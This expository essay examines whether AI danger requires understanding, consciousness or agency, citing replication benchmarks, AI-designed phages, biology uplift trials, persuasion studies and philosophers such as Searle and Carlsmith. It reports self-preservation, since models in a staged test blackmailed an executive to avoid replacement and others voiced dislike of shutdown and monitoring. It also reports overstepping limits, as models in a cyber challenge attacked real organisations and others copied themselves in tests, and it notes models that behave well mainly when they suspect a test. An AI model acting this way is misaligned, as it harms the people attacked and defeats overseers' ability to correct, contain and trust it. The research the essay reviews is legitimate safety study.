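Like a language model without a prompt, a virus on a door handle is inactive. It becomes active only inside a living cell, whose machinery copies it. Cells are everywhere and nobody has to decide to supply them, whereas a prompt usually comes from a person. But a program can also supply prompts, by feeding the model its own output and the results of acting on that output. One instruction from a person can then lead to hours of activity that nobody asked for.

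In July 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, gave several models a cyber security challenge. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, they ran it 122 times, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of those runs, the system took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations outside the test. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Nobody prompted each harmful step, but the researchers started every run and could stop it.

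A model that could copy itself to new computers would be harder to stop. The AI Security Institute has a set of 20 tests, called RepliBench, for the skills this would take, including buying computing power and passing the identity checks that financial companies require. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives results for 11 of the tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time.

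The same document says that models are currently unlikely to replicate successfully in real-world conditions. A real attempt would have to carry out many actions in sequence without anyone noticing, while the tests are simplified versions of the separate steps. The models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and keep their access. According to the AI Security Institute, a model that fails some of the tasks probably can't replicate, but a model that passes all of them might still be unable to. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model would try to replicate unprompted, and that the institute had seen no evidence of a model doing so.

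Epidemiologists have a simple way to work out what an unreliable replicator could do. Let p be the chance that one attempt produces a working copy elsewhere, and n the number of attempts a copy makes before someone removes it. Each copy then produces on average

R = n × p

new copies. The population grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it stays below. Suppose replication has four stages and a model completes each one 60% of the time. It completes all four in 0.6⁴, or about 13%, of attempts. If defenders remove each copy after five attempts, R is 0.65, and one escaped copy leads to about three copies in total, itself included, before the chain ends. With eight attempts per copy, R is 1.04 and the population grows slowly. The numbers are invented, but they show that a model could fail most of the time and still spread, and that quick removal could stop even a fairly capable one.

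More recent tests have combined the steps. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* describes an experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told several models to copy themselves to other computers on a controlled network. Some of them did. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who was not involved, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" because the researchers had planted weaknesses for the models to find. He also pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would be very noticeable. In the formula, well-defended machines lower p and noticeable transfers lower n.

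Smaller models would attract less attention. In October 2026 Anthropic warned that AI models might be able to spread across the internet by themselves before the end of the year if they kept improving at their past rate. The Indian Express' *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company got a small Google model to replicate across a simplified test network. Models of that size could already do many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Some experts doubted that such models could find enough computing power to run independently, and some accused the company of exaggerating for commercial reasons.

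The objection is therefore right about nearly all language models in use today, which run where their owners put them. It is a weaker guide to future models, because a system that produces one token at a time could in principle replicate, and only a lack of skill and the strength of computer defences currently prevent this.

### A predictor that wrote viruses

A model that can't replicate itself can still produce something that can. For example, if a model wrote a working computer worm and somebody released it, the worm could spread without further prompts to the model. Biologists have shown that a model that predicts DNA instead of words can produce living material that replicates.

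DNA is a sequence of four chemical letters, and a genome language model learns to compute

P(next letter | sequence so far).

The loss works as it does for text. A model that has learned nothing about genomes gives each of the four DNA letters a probability of 0.25, for a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39 per letter. To lower the loss, it has to learn regularities in real genomes, and many of those exist because organisms without them died. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, helped to develop a family of these models called Evo and trained them on the genomes of many organisms, including more than two million phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria.

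*Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, by King, Driscoll and colleagues, reported the first complete genomes designed this way. It appeared online in September 2025 and in the journal Science in August 2026. The template was ΦX174, a phage whose genome has 5,386 letters and 11 genes. Some genes overlap, so changing one letter can alter two proteins. The team tested 285 of the models' designs, and 16 (5.6%) were working viruses.

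People made many of the important decisions. Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025) explains that the researchers chose the template, decided what a promising sequence had to look like and narrowed thousands of candidates down to those worth building. The models wrote out each sequence, which Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* describes as generating the genomes "from scratch", but the results stayed close to nature. The 16 viruses had between 67 and 392 mutations compared with their nearest natural relatives, and the one with the most was still 93% identical to its relative.

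The models produced combinations that people had missed. One virus contained a packaging protein from a distantly related phage. Earlier attempts to engineer this substitution had failed, but it worked here because the models had also made compensating changes elsewhere. When the team bred three strains of bacteria that resisted ΦX174, mixtures of the new phages overcame the resistance in all three, while ΦX174 alone failed. The medical purpose of the research is to develop phages that might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

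None of these viruses was a threat to people. The developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, and the institute says that Evo therefore cannot generate them. The laboratory used harmless bacteria, and of the eight strains tested, all 16 phages grew only on the intended strain and one close relative. The safeguard against human viruses depended on the developers' choice to exclude them from the data, because next-letter prediction does not provide one by itself.

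This is better evidence for premise 1 than most of what chatbots can do, because these genome models learned by prediction alone. The phages kill bacteria even if Bender and Koller's argument about words and meaning applies fully to Evo and it doesn't understand what a bacterium is. But the evidence covers one of the simplest kinds of virus, designed close to a natural template by a model with specialised training. Premise 3, which concerns access to the world, also depended on a laboratory, because skilled people had to build and test the designs.

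### When a person does the planning

The phage researchers chose the purpose their model served, and it was a good one. Someone with a bad purpose could direct a model in the same way, and some people who worry about AI think this could lead to disaster sooner than a machine pursuing its own goals.

Their case starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns all available matter into paperclips, including people. Capability alone would not be enough for the machine to do this. Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, argues that an AI system becomes a threat to humanity's future when it combines advanced capability with the ability to plan towards objectives and an awareness of what gaining power over people would achieve.

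In a modified version of the paperclip story, the machine is superb at production and any other task it gets, but it cannot plan strategically and has no awareness of its situation. An ambitious person writes the plan and gives the machine one piece at a time, judges when to act and when to lie low, keeps the authorities from noticing, and runs more copies as the money comes in. If the plan succeeds, everyone else permanently loses control of the future, as they would have under Bostrom's machine. Stuxnet is a small real example of this division of labour, since the worm supplied the technical ability to carry out a strategy that people had devised.

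One objection is that the person and the machine together can plan, know their situation and are highly capable, which is everything on Carlsmith's list. The pair is therefore the kind of agent he fears, and the story doesn't describe a catastrophe without agency. This seems right about the pair, at least on definitions of agency that allow an agent to have parts. But it doesn't show that a mere predictor is harmless, because the predictor contributes just as much to the catastrophe whether or not we call the pair an agent.

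How to prevent the harm also depends on whether a person or the machine does the planning. Police can investigate and arrest a person, who has to communicate, spend money and perhaps recruit helpers, all of which leaves evidence. A person can also direct only so many copies of a machine at once. Most of these limits would not apply to a machine that planned for itself, which makes it more frightening. But a human plotter needs only a less advanced machine, which will probably exist earlier.

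The danger is partly the old problem of powerful tools in the wrong hands. But language models spread more easily than nuclear weapons, which require scarce materials and a large industry. Anyone who has a model's files can copy them in minutes, and the same model may help with fraud, hacking and chemistry. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but the AI Security Institute has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, though some took much longer than others. For requests about biological misuse, experts needed about 40 times as long to break one model's safeguards as those of another released six months earlier. Models whose parameters anyone can download are harder to protect because users can remove the safeguards, and the institute estimates that these models are only four to eight months behind the best private ones.

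The modified story assumes that the machine lets its user do much more than they could without it. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer so far depends on the type of harm.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test in biology, a randomised trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work through tasks modelled on producing a virus. The participants had goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or human help. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, with the filters against dangerous biology questions switched off.

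Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed an effect. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

Other measurements suggest that the models helped a little. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks, they estimated that a model would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing that the main results were too sparse, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

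The models did much better when the task was to write a procedure rather than carry one out, as the objection from understanding predicts. In a separate study, the AI Security Institute found that non-experts with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the group with models would have. Participants in both groups of the earlier trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because a video shows what a person's hands should be doing.

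The trial is still weak evidence about the future, or even about late 2026. It used models from summer 2025, which often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and later models may make fewer of these mistakes. It also tested only beginners. A trained biologist with bad intentions already has the practical skills, and might gain more from a model's knowledge or might gain nothing because they already have that knowledge.

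### Persuasion

Persuasion requires only words, so this obstacle does not apply. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated their agreement again. The results below compare the change in agreement with that of people who had a neutral chat about something else.

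| Human persuaders | Points gained by the humans | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. The researchers later let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After this coaching, the AI still led by 4.1 points.

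The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed. It then used about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims strongly predicted how persuasive each group was, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. The AI won mainly by supplying more information faster, and the objection from understanding doesn't address that advantage. A system could win this way even if each of its arguments were shallower than a champion debater's.

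In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence, and the same persuasive skill would be useful to a fraudster.

Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the humans' had fallen from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when participants made a new decision about four and a half months later. Lasting influence on public opinion would therefore probably take repeated conversations with people who are less willing to chat than paid volunteers, whereas a scam needs to work only once.

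The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and a program with enough computing power can hold that many at once. A person with a bad cause used to need a large staff of persuaders, some of whom might refuse or talk to the police. The AI systems in these experiments had all gone through post-training, so the results don't show how well a base model would do.

### Trusting a machine that does not understand

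Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people could hardly tell when a persuader was wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05, where 1 is perfect) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants who heard them felt they had learned just as much.

A system can also be dangerous because it doesn't understand what it writes. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors warned about this in the paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots". People naturally treat fluent language as the work of someone who means it and can answer for it, and a language model's text looks the same whether or not it is true. In one of their examples, a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, and the site's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack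 them". Israeli police trusted the translation and arrested him, although neither he nor the software had meant a threat.

In *The AI Mirror* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor compares AI systems to mirrors because they produce a convincing image of human thought without thinking. She worries less about machines turning against us than about people handing over their judgement to systems that reflect what humans have already said, and losing confidence in their own ability to judge.

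Both arguments start from the sceptic's description of a language model but lead to the opposite conclusion about safety. If the model is only autocomplete, that is a reason to keep it away from drug prescriptions and power stations. Saying that there's nothing to worry about because "it's only autocomplete" assumes that people will treat it as autocomplete, and they often don't. The AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public connections between AI systems and financial tools, and found that new ones increasingly allowed a system to carry out transactions rather than only read data.

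People don't always trust these systems too much. In another of the institute's experiments, people who researched political questions with a chatbot ended up as well informed as people who used ordinary internet searches. In the laboratory trial, participants who used language models became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping them. They could judge this by whether their experiments worked. Misplaced trust should last longest where mistakes are slow to show, as when a wrong dose harms a patient months later.

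It can also turn small errors into large ones, because many organisations may rely on the same model. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of adopting a dangerous dosing rule. If they decide independently, about ten will adopt it, and it is extremely unlikely that 30 or more will. If they all follow one model that has a 1% chance of recommending the rule, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none adopt it and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

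## Does danger require consciousness?

A hospital that adopts a model's wrong dosing rule harms its patients whether or not the model feels anything. But that harm is an accident, whereas murderers and tyrants frighten us because of what they want. On one influential view, only conscious beings can want anything. If so, premise 4 (that harm needs neither understanding nor feeling) may hold for accidents and misuse but fail for the case people fear most, a machine that sets out to destroy us.

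### Experience and its lookalikes

Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as what it is like to taste chocolate. In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025, revised May 2026), the neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen distinguishes experience from other things called consciousness. One is what philosophers call "access consciousness", which means that information is available to guide reasoning and action. A satnav that detects a traffic jam and plans a route around it arguably has access consciousness, and VanRullen considers it trivially present in most recent AI systems. He also doesn't count self-description as a sign of experience. A chatbot says "I" and appears to report on its own thoughts because its training encouraged such text.

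A model's description of itself can still affect its behaviour, whether or not the description is true. Chua and colleagues (2026) trained models further on text in which the speaker claimed to be conscious. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) reports that the models then expressed sadness about being shut down, a dislike of having their reasoning monitored and a wish for lasting memory, none of which was in the training text. They remained cooperative on practical tasks. The role-play account would explain these new preferences in the same way as it explains Bing Chat's talk of survival.

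Intelligence is distinct from consciousness. In an interview quoted in Commonweal, the philosopher David Chalmers describes intelligence as a matter of what a system can do, above all whether it can find the right means to its ends. A newborn baby presumably feels pain but can't solve any problems, while a pocket calculator multiplies faster than any adult and presumably feels nothing.

### Searle's argument

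The best-known argument that danger requires consciousness comes from John Searle, the Berkeley philosopher whose death in September 2025 Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025) reported. In October 2014 The New York Review of Books published "What Your Computer Can't Know", his review of two books, one of which was Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had warned that machines far more intelligent than people might wipe them out. Searle answered that there was no real danger of computers doing this "all by themselves". His reasoning has three premises:

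- A. A malicious superintelligence is a danger only if its malice is real.
- B. Real motives require consciousness.
- C. Computers are not conscious.

Searle agreed that a machine can fly a plane or win at chess without consciousness, because appropriate behaviour is enough for those tasks. He thought malice was different because we fear the motive itself, and he concluded that a machine without real motives gives us nothing to fear.

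B comes from Searle's view of the mind. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017), a blog post with long extracts from his work, quotes a 1995 book in which he calls it incoherent to suppose that people unconsciously follow rules that they could not, even in principle, become conscious of. On that view, a person's unconscious grudge can be a real motive because the person could become aware of it, but a computer's cannot, because a computer has no awareness.

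For C, Searle relied on his "Chinese room" thought experiment of 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a huge set of instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions, and by following the instructions he passes out answers so good that the people outside think he is fluent, though he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program doesn't make a computer understand anything, because the computer also only follows instructions. The 2014 review also argues that a pocket calculator doesn't literally add. The changes in its electrical states count as addition only because conscious people interpret them that way.

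Searle still accepted that misuse could be catastrophic, because he found it "easy to imagine" a conscious person programming robots to kill every human in sight. He also allowed that engineers might one day build a conscious machine. Just as an artificial heart pumps blood without being made of muscle, an artificial brain might produce consciousness in some other material, provided that it reproduced the brain's causal powers and didn't merely simulate them. In an earlier exchange with the biologist John Maynard Smith in The New York Review of Books, Searle denied having shown that a computer can't be conscious. He claimed only that running a program is not enough to guarantee consciousness. This claim is weaker than C, because a computer could be conscious for some other reason, such as the physics of its chips.

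### Which premise the critics reject

Few of the critics say much about C, though a commenter in Forumite's thread *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022) objects that Searle compares a person with a spell-checking program and then draws a conclusion about every possible computer. But even if computers are never conscious, the argument still depends on A, which most of the critics attack.

In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, Bill Hibbard (2014) rejects the claim that an AI must be conscious to be dangerous. He argues that the danger lies in its behaviour, and notes that Google went to great lengths to make its self-driving cars safe although nobody suspected the cars of malice. Searle had written that if the inner processes of an artificial brain are wrong, "the behavior that results is irrelevant", which Hibbard thinks is backwards. Searle was discussing how to build an artificial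 mind, and he may well be right for that purpose, but behaviour does matter when judging whether a system is safe.

Something without malice can still kill people, as smallpox did. Searle's argument rules out malice as the cause of a catastrophe, but he treats it as ruling out the catastrophe itself.

It also misses Bostrom's own position, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, pointed out in 2015. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* quotes Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In his book, Bostrom warns of a machine that is extremely good at planning and science and pursues a badly chosen objective. People would be in its way, much as native species are in the way of an invasive one, which can drive them to extinction without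 hating them. MIRI also mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because defective software did something its programmers had not intended.

Luciano Floridi, who wrote the other book under review, didn't find Searle's point reassuring. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he agreed that digital systems can't think and called them no cleverer than a toaster, but he thought it more urgent to ask what the world around them was gradually enabling them to do.

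Searle's defenders have one good reply to examples like Knight Capital. Tamlyn Hunt argued in Scientific American's *Here's Why AI May Be Extremely Dangerous* that consciousness hardly matters to safety because a nuclear bomb can kill millions without being conscious. A fact-checker writing in Splice Today's *The Specter of Conscious Machines* found the comparison insufficient, since Hunt was also warning of an AI that would manipulate people into doing its "will". That is a fair complaint, because a bomb doesn't look for a way around obstacles. Malicious people do, which is largely why malice frightens us.

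A chess program searches for another line of attack when one is blocked, though only on a chessboard. Searle denied that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, literally played chess, because it wasn't conscious. MIRI asks the reader to imagine standing on a giant board where Deep Blue directs a robotic knight that crushes whatever it captures. Someone in that position would care about which outcomes the machine tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, not about whether it meets the definition of a chess player.

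The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the point in terms of prediction, in a passage that VanRullen quotes. Suppose you analyse a program and find that running it will destroy the human race. You then learn that the program will also be conscious. Russell asks whether this would change your prediction, and answers that it makes "absolutely no difference". In symbols,

P(harm | program, conscious) = P(harm | program).

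This is convincing as long as we know what the program will do, and with a large neural network we usually don't. Suppose engineers could build 1,000 systems, 500 of them conscious, and that 25 of the conscious systems and 50 of the others would harm people. Someone who knows nothing about a particular system should put its chance of harm at 7.5%, and should lower this to 5% on learning that it is conscious. Someone who already knows what the system will do learns nothing more about its danger from being told that it is conscious. Russell's example therefore shows that consciousness adds no danger beyond what the system does. Consciousness could still be evidence about a system that we don't fully understand, if it correlated with better or worse behaviour and if anyone could detect it. VanRullen thinks that nobody can reliably detect it today.

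### A murderer who feels nothing

Philosophers isolate this question with a thought experiment about "zombies", which behave exactly like ordinary people but have no experience at all. Suppose a murderer has a zombie twin. Both men buy a knife, wait in the same alley, kill someone and run when they hear a siren. A detective can predict the twin's next move by asking what a man with a grudge would do, and a locked door stops either man equally well.

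The same goes for the feelings that hold people back. If the sound of a child crying would make the human murderer drop his knife, the twin drops his too. He feels no pity, but his stopping protects the victim just as well. The difference between the twins matters for other questions, such as whether the zombie deserves blame and whether prison would be cruel to him. MIRI has a similar example about bears. Discovering that bears are conscious would affect how we ought to treat them, but campers would probably protect themselves as before.

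In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, an article on Oxford University Press's blog, Olle Häggström uses the zombie to argue against Searle. He grants C for the sake of argument, calls both A and B highly questionable, and argues mainly against A. Searle had admitted that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate everything a human brain does outwardly. Such a duplicate would contain structures that function as beliefs and desires, which Häggström calls "z-beliefs" and "z-desires". A person can come to want Manchester United to win the league, or to want humanity dead, so a duplicate could form the corresponding z-desires. Searle would have to accept this or withdraw his admission.

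For readers who find brain duplicates far-fetched, Häggström describes a chess program that improves by playing against itself. It may learn to rate certain positions highly when both its rooks are on the c-file, although no programmer told it to, and it will then tend to move its rooks there. The moves are just as strong if we call this tendency a z-desire rather than a desire. Häggström asks why a superintelligent machine with the task of making paperclips couldn't form a z-desire to remove the people who might interfere.

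The chess example shows that a machine doesn't need consciousness to form new aims in pursuit of an old one. But the program's discovery concerned a game with fixed rules on 64 squares, while a paperclip-making machine's plan against humanity would need an accurate model of the world and some way to act in it. The example doesn't show that any machine will have these.

The zombie thought experiment is weak evidence in one respect, because it assumes that the twin behaves the same. If experience helps produce human behaviour, a real person who lost it might stand in the alley and do nothing. The thought experiment shows that consciousness isn't itself part of what makes something dangerous, but it can't show that an unconscious system could do everything a murderer does. That depends on how brains and computers work, so an argument from definitions can't settle it.

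### Two separate scales

VanRullen tries to separate intelligence from consciousness by putting them on different axes of a graph. He considers the risk that an AI system with both the ability and the objective to eradicate humanity would do so. He argues that, to a first approximation, this risk rises with intelligence and doesn't depend on consciousness. A superintelligent system without consciousness would therefore be much more dangerous than a conscious system with little intelligence.

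He asks what would happen if a magic wand made an existing AI conscious without changing its intelligence. He answers that it would be a conscious being about as intelligent as a cockroach or a mouse, or perhaps a parrot if it was a language model. It is hard to see why that would lead to doomsday.

Comparing the systems of 2026 to mice seems to underrate them, since some attacked real organisations during the AI Security Institute's cyber security challenge. VanRullen defends his low rating by arguing that current systems still generalise poorly beyond their training, and that they score well on tests because training now covers so much. But his argument doesn't depend on the low rating. If the wand gave consciousness to a model that can break into servers, the servers would be in as much danger as before.

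VanRullen's reasons for rating current AI low on consciousness are more tentative. He assumes that experience requires "grounding", a connection between a mind's symbols and what it sees, touches, remembers and does. Bender and Koller said much the same about meaning. He also assumes that a model trained on text lacks such connections. In models that also process images or control machines, he thinks, they are mostly added to a system built around language, whereas animals have them from the start. He accepts that these assumptions are unproven. Some theories of consciousness rule out consciousness in ordinary computers, while Geoffrey Hinton believes that today's language models are already conscious. VanRullen notes that if Hinton is right, AI consciousness doesn't immediately cause human extinction, since humans are still here.

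Treating intelligence and consciousness as independent is only a first approximation, and VanRullen discusses two ways in which consciousness could affect the risk indirectly. Consciousness might give a system empathy, which would lower the risk, or advanced intelligence might require consciousness, in which case the two would not be independent.

### Would conscious machines be kinder?

Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, argues that machines without consciousness are more dangerous than conscious ones. In an essay reported by Futurism, he describes consciousness as part of how evolution made people empathetic, and writes that without it "we would necessarily be sociopaths". Chatbots can imitate people without being conscious. In an earlier paper that VanRullen quotes, Graziano calls the danger "infinitely greater with sociopathic computers" and says that giving them consciousness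 is of the utmost priority.

This contradicts Russell less directly than it seems to, because Graziano means something particular by consciousness. In *The Attention Schema Theory* (2017), he argues that the brain directs its attention and keeps a simplified model of what that attention is doing. This model leads the brain to claim, with great confidence, that it has a subjective awareness beyond anything physical. The theory explains how the claim arises but doesn't address whether such a nonphysical awareness exists. According to the paper, a machine with the right self-model would "believe" that it is conscious and act accordingly. Graziano expects such a machine to be better at attributing minds to people, and so to treat them with more care.

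If philosophical zombies are possible, one could have such a self-model too. Graziano's claim is therefore about a mechanism that changes behaviour, and Russell could accept that it matters without giving up his point. Chella's *Artificial consciousness* (2023) describes, for example, a robot designed by the roboticist Minoru Asada. It has a model of a pain-sensing nervous system and another of mirror neurons, which are brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same. Asada wanted the robot to pick up others' distress, as people do. If it then stops hurting someone who cries out, that person is safer whether or not the robot feels anything.

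It is also doubtful that consciousness makes even people kind. Nearly every murderer was presumably conscious, and VanRullen mentions the objection that humans are the main source of existential threats so far, including nuclear weapons. Understanding other people's feelings can help someone comfort, exploit or torture them, depending on what else that person cares about. VanRullen claims only that empathy could make a machine safer, and adds that empathy with humans may also require a human-like body or an ability to model other minds.

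Other writers suspect that conscious machines would be worse. In *Sentient AI*, Gary Marcus complains that we can't even control language models and asks whether we want to open "another, perhaps even riskier box". An essay in Nautilus argues that we should not be trying to build conscious machines. No experiment can currently show whether Graziano or these writers are right, because nobody knows how to make two machines that differ only in whether they are conscious.

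Graziano thinks language models have some pieces of the puzzle but lack the stable, automatic self-model that people have, according to *Michael Graziano*, PRISM's summary of a later interview. He advises building machines that can model themselves and other minds, so that they are cooperative by nature. Developers could follow this advice and measure the results without settling whether the machines feel anything.

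### When consciousness would matter

Consciousness would matter a great deal if some dangerous abilities were impossible without it. VanRullen calls this possibility "conscious supremacy", a term he adapts from the neuroscientist Ken Mogi. Mogi modelled it on the claim that quantum computers can do things that ordinary ones can't. Abilities that might require consciousness include forming new concepts, monitoring one's own thinking and reasoning slowly and deliberately. MIRI concedes that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule out this possibility.

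If conscious supremacy is true, the consequences depend on whether a computer can be conscious. If it can, companies competing to build more capable systems will eventually make them conscious, perhaps without meaning to. Danger and consciousness would then increase together, although the harm would still come from the systems' abilities. If a computer can't be conscious, Searle's conclusion has a much better argument than the one he gave. A machine would need abilities that only conscious beings have in order to overpower humanity, so no computer could ever do it. This argument doesn't depend on whether malice is real. Searle could not easily use it, however, because he had admitted that an unconscious computer might duplicate all the outward behavior of a human brain.

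Consciousness could also make a machine dangerous by giving it a grievance. VanRullen imagines conscious systems suffering because people treat them as mindless tools, and turning against those people as a result. This would add to the danger only if suffering made a machine do something that no unconscious process would. A language model can already play the part of a mistreated servant, whether or not it suffers.

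Beliefs about consciousness can cause harm even when they are wrong. VanRullen warns that someone convinced that a chatbot is suffering might hurt themselves or others to try to help it. This could happen even if the chatbot isn't conscious, as long as the text it produces is convincing.

Conscious supremacy would give the most protection of these possibilities, but only against abilities that computers don't yet have. AI systems have already out-argued champion debaters and attacked real organisations during a test, so either such abilities don't require consciousness or computers can be conscious.

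## Does danger require agency?

The objection from goals, in its most general form, is that a system that wants nothing, however clever, won't resist being switched off, scheme against people or try to gain power. Amanda Gefter writes in Quanta Magazine, "It's not intelligence we fear, but desire." Someone who holds this view can accept that a machine without experience could out-argue a champion debater or break into a server and still see no threat in it, because having an ability is different from wanting to use it.

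### A machine that wants nothing

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that stories about machines taking over depend on two meanings of the word "goal". An animal's goals are drives that persist across situations and serve its own survival, while a program's "goal" is a narrow target that applies in one context and involves no notion of a self. A fox gets hungry without being given a task, but a chatbot does nothing until somebody sends it a message.

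Animals have drives such as self-preservation because ancestors without them left fewer descendants. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, thinks the race between AI companies already exposes their systems to natural selection. *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (Boudry, 2026) instead compares AI development to the domestication of animals, because people decide which systems "reproduce" and choose friendly, obedient ones. Boudry also borrows the engineer Eric Drexler's point that developers select parameters and training procedures, and no whole system has to survive. A single product may start dozens of models for a brief task and then stop them, so it isn't clear what would be preserving itself.

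Boudry applies the same reasoning to deception. A moth whose wing markings fool birds knows nothing about deceit, but the genes for the markings spread when birds are fooled. A deployed language model gets no comparable benefit from misleading a user, because its future doesn't depend on whether the user believes it.

Three critics of Boudry replied in the journal PNAS that people will have to select AI systems by their behaviour, because nobody understands their inner workings. Boudry largely accepts this, but points out that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a dog doesn't know when a breeder is assessing its temper, whereas some language models write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. Selecting systems by their test results may therefore produce ones that behave well mainly when they are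 being tested.

Even people who think AI could destroy humanity accept part of Boudry's argument. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated a 5% chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, and later raised this to more than 10%. His worry is specifically about systems that seek power. He writes that other systems could still do a lot of harm, but only with the power they already have, and they won't try to keep that power when people move to stop them. He finds it much harder to see how people would fail to contain them in time. Whether a language model belongs in this less worrying group depends on what counts as agency, which people define in very different ways.

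### Four accounts of agency

The least demanding account of agency, from AI textbooks, is that an agent observes its surroundings and acts on them in a closed loop, so that its actions affect what it observes next. A thermostat qualifies, because it turns on the heating and then measures a warmer room. A chess program does too, since its move affects its opponent's reply. A virus particle barely qualifies, because it reacts to the surface of a cell but doesn't adjust its behaviour according to the result. Unless a user answers, a base model gets back only its own words. Giving it tools closes the loop, because programs then return the results of its commands.

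The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a more demanding account in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*. For Dennett, a system is an agent if people can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational being with beliefs and desires. The chess program clearly qualifies, because hardly anyone could work out its next move by tracing its code, but anyone who knows the game can predict that it will usually take an undefended queen. Saying that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees tells us no more than knowing how its switch works. Ascribing goals to a virus helps to predict the behaviour of the lineage rather than the particle. For example, if we ask what would help the virus spread, we can predict that it may come to evade a common vaccine.

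When a base model writes text, it is most useful to ascribe goals to the character who is speaking. If the speaker is a dishonest car dealer, we can guess his next lie, but no single set of goals predicts what the model will write across all documents. When a model has tools, we can often predict what it will do from its assigned task, for as long as the task lasts.

Carlsmith has in mind a narrower kind of agent, one that uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It also has what he calls strategic awareness, meaning that its model covers the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. For example, it could predict the consequences of resisting a shutdown roughly as well as a person could, and it would use those predictions in its plans. He emphasises planning partly because people will loosely say a microwave is "trying" to warm food, but are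 less tempted to say it is planning to.

Carlsmith counts AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, as a planner, but its model of the world covers only the game board and contains no information about power over people. A base model is harder to classify. Writing an excellent business plan on request doesn't make it an agent, because it didn't choose the plan to promote an objective of its own. It might still plan internally to produce the text, as Claude did when it chose a rhyme before writing the line. A model with tools can also carry out the plan it writes. In the blackmail experiment, some models used an executive's secret to try to stop him from replacing them, which comes close to Carlsmith's description, at least for one session in a staged scenario.

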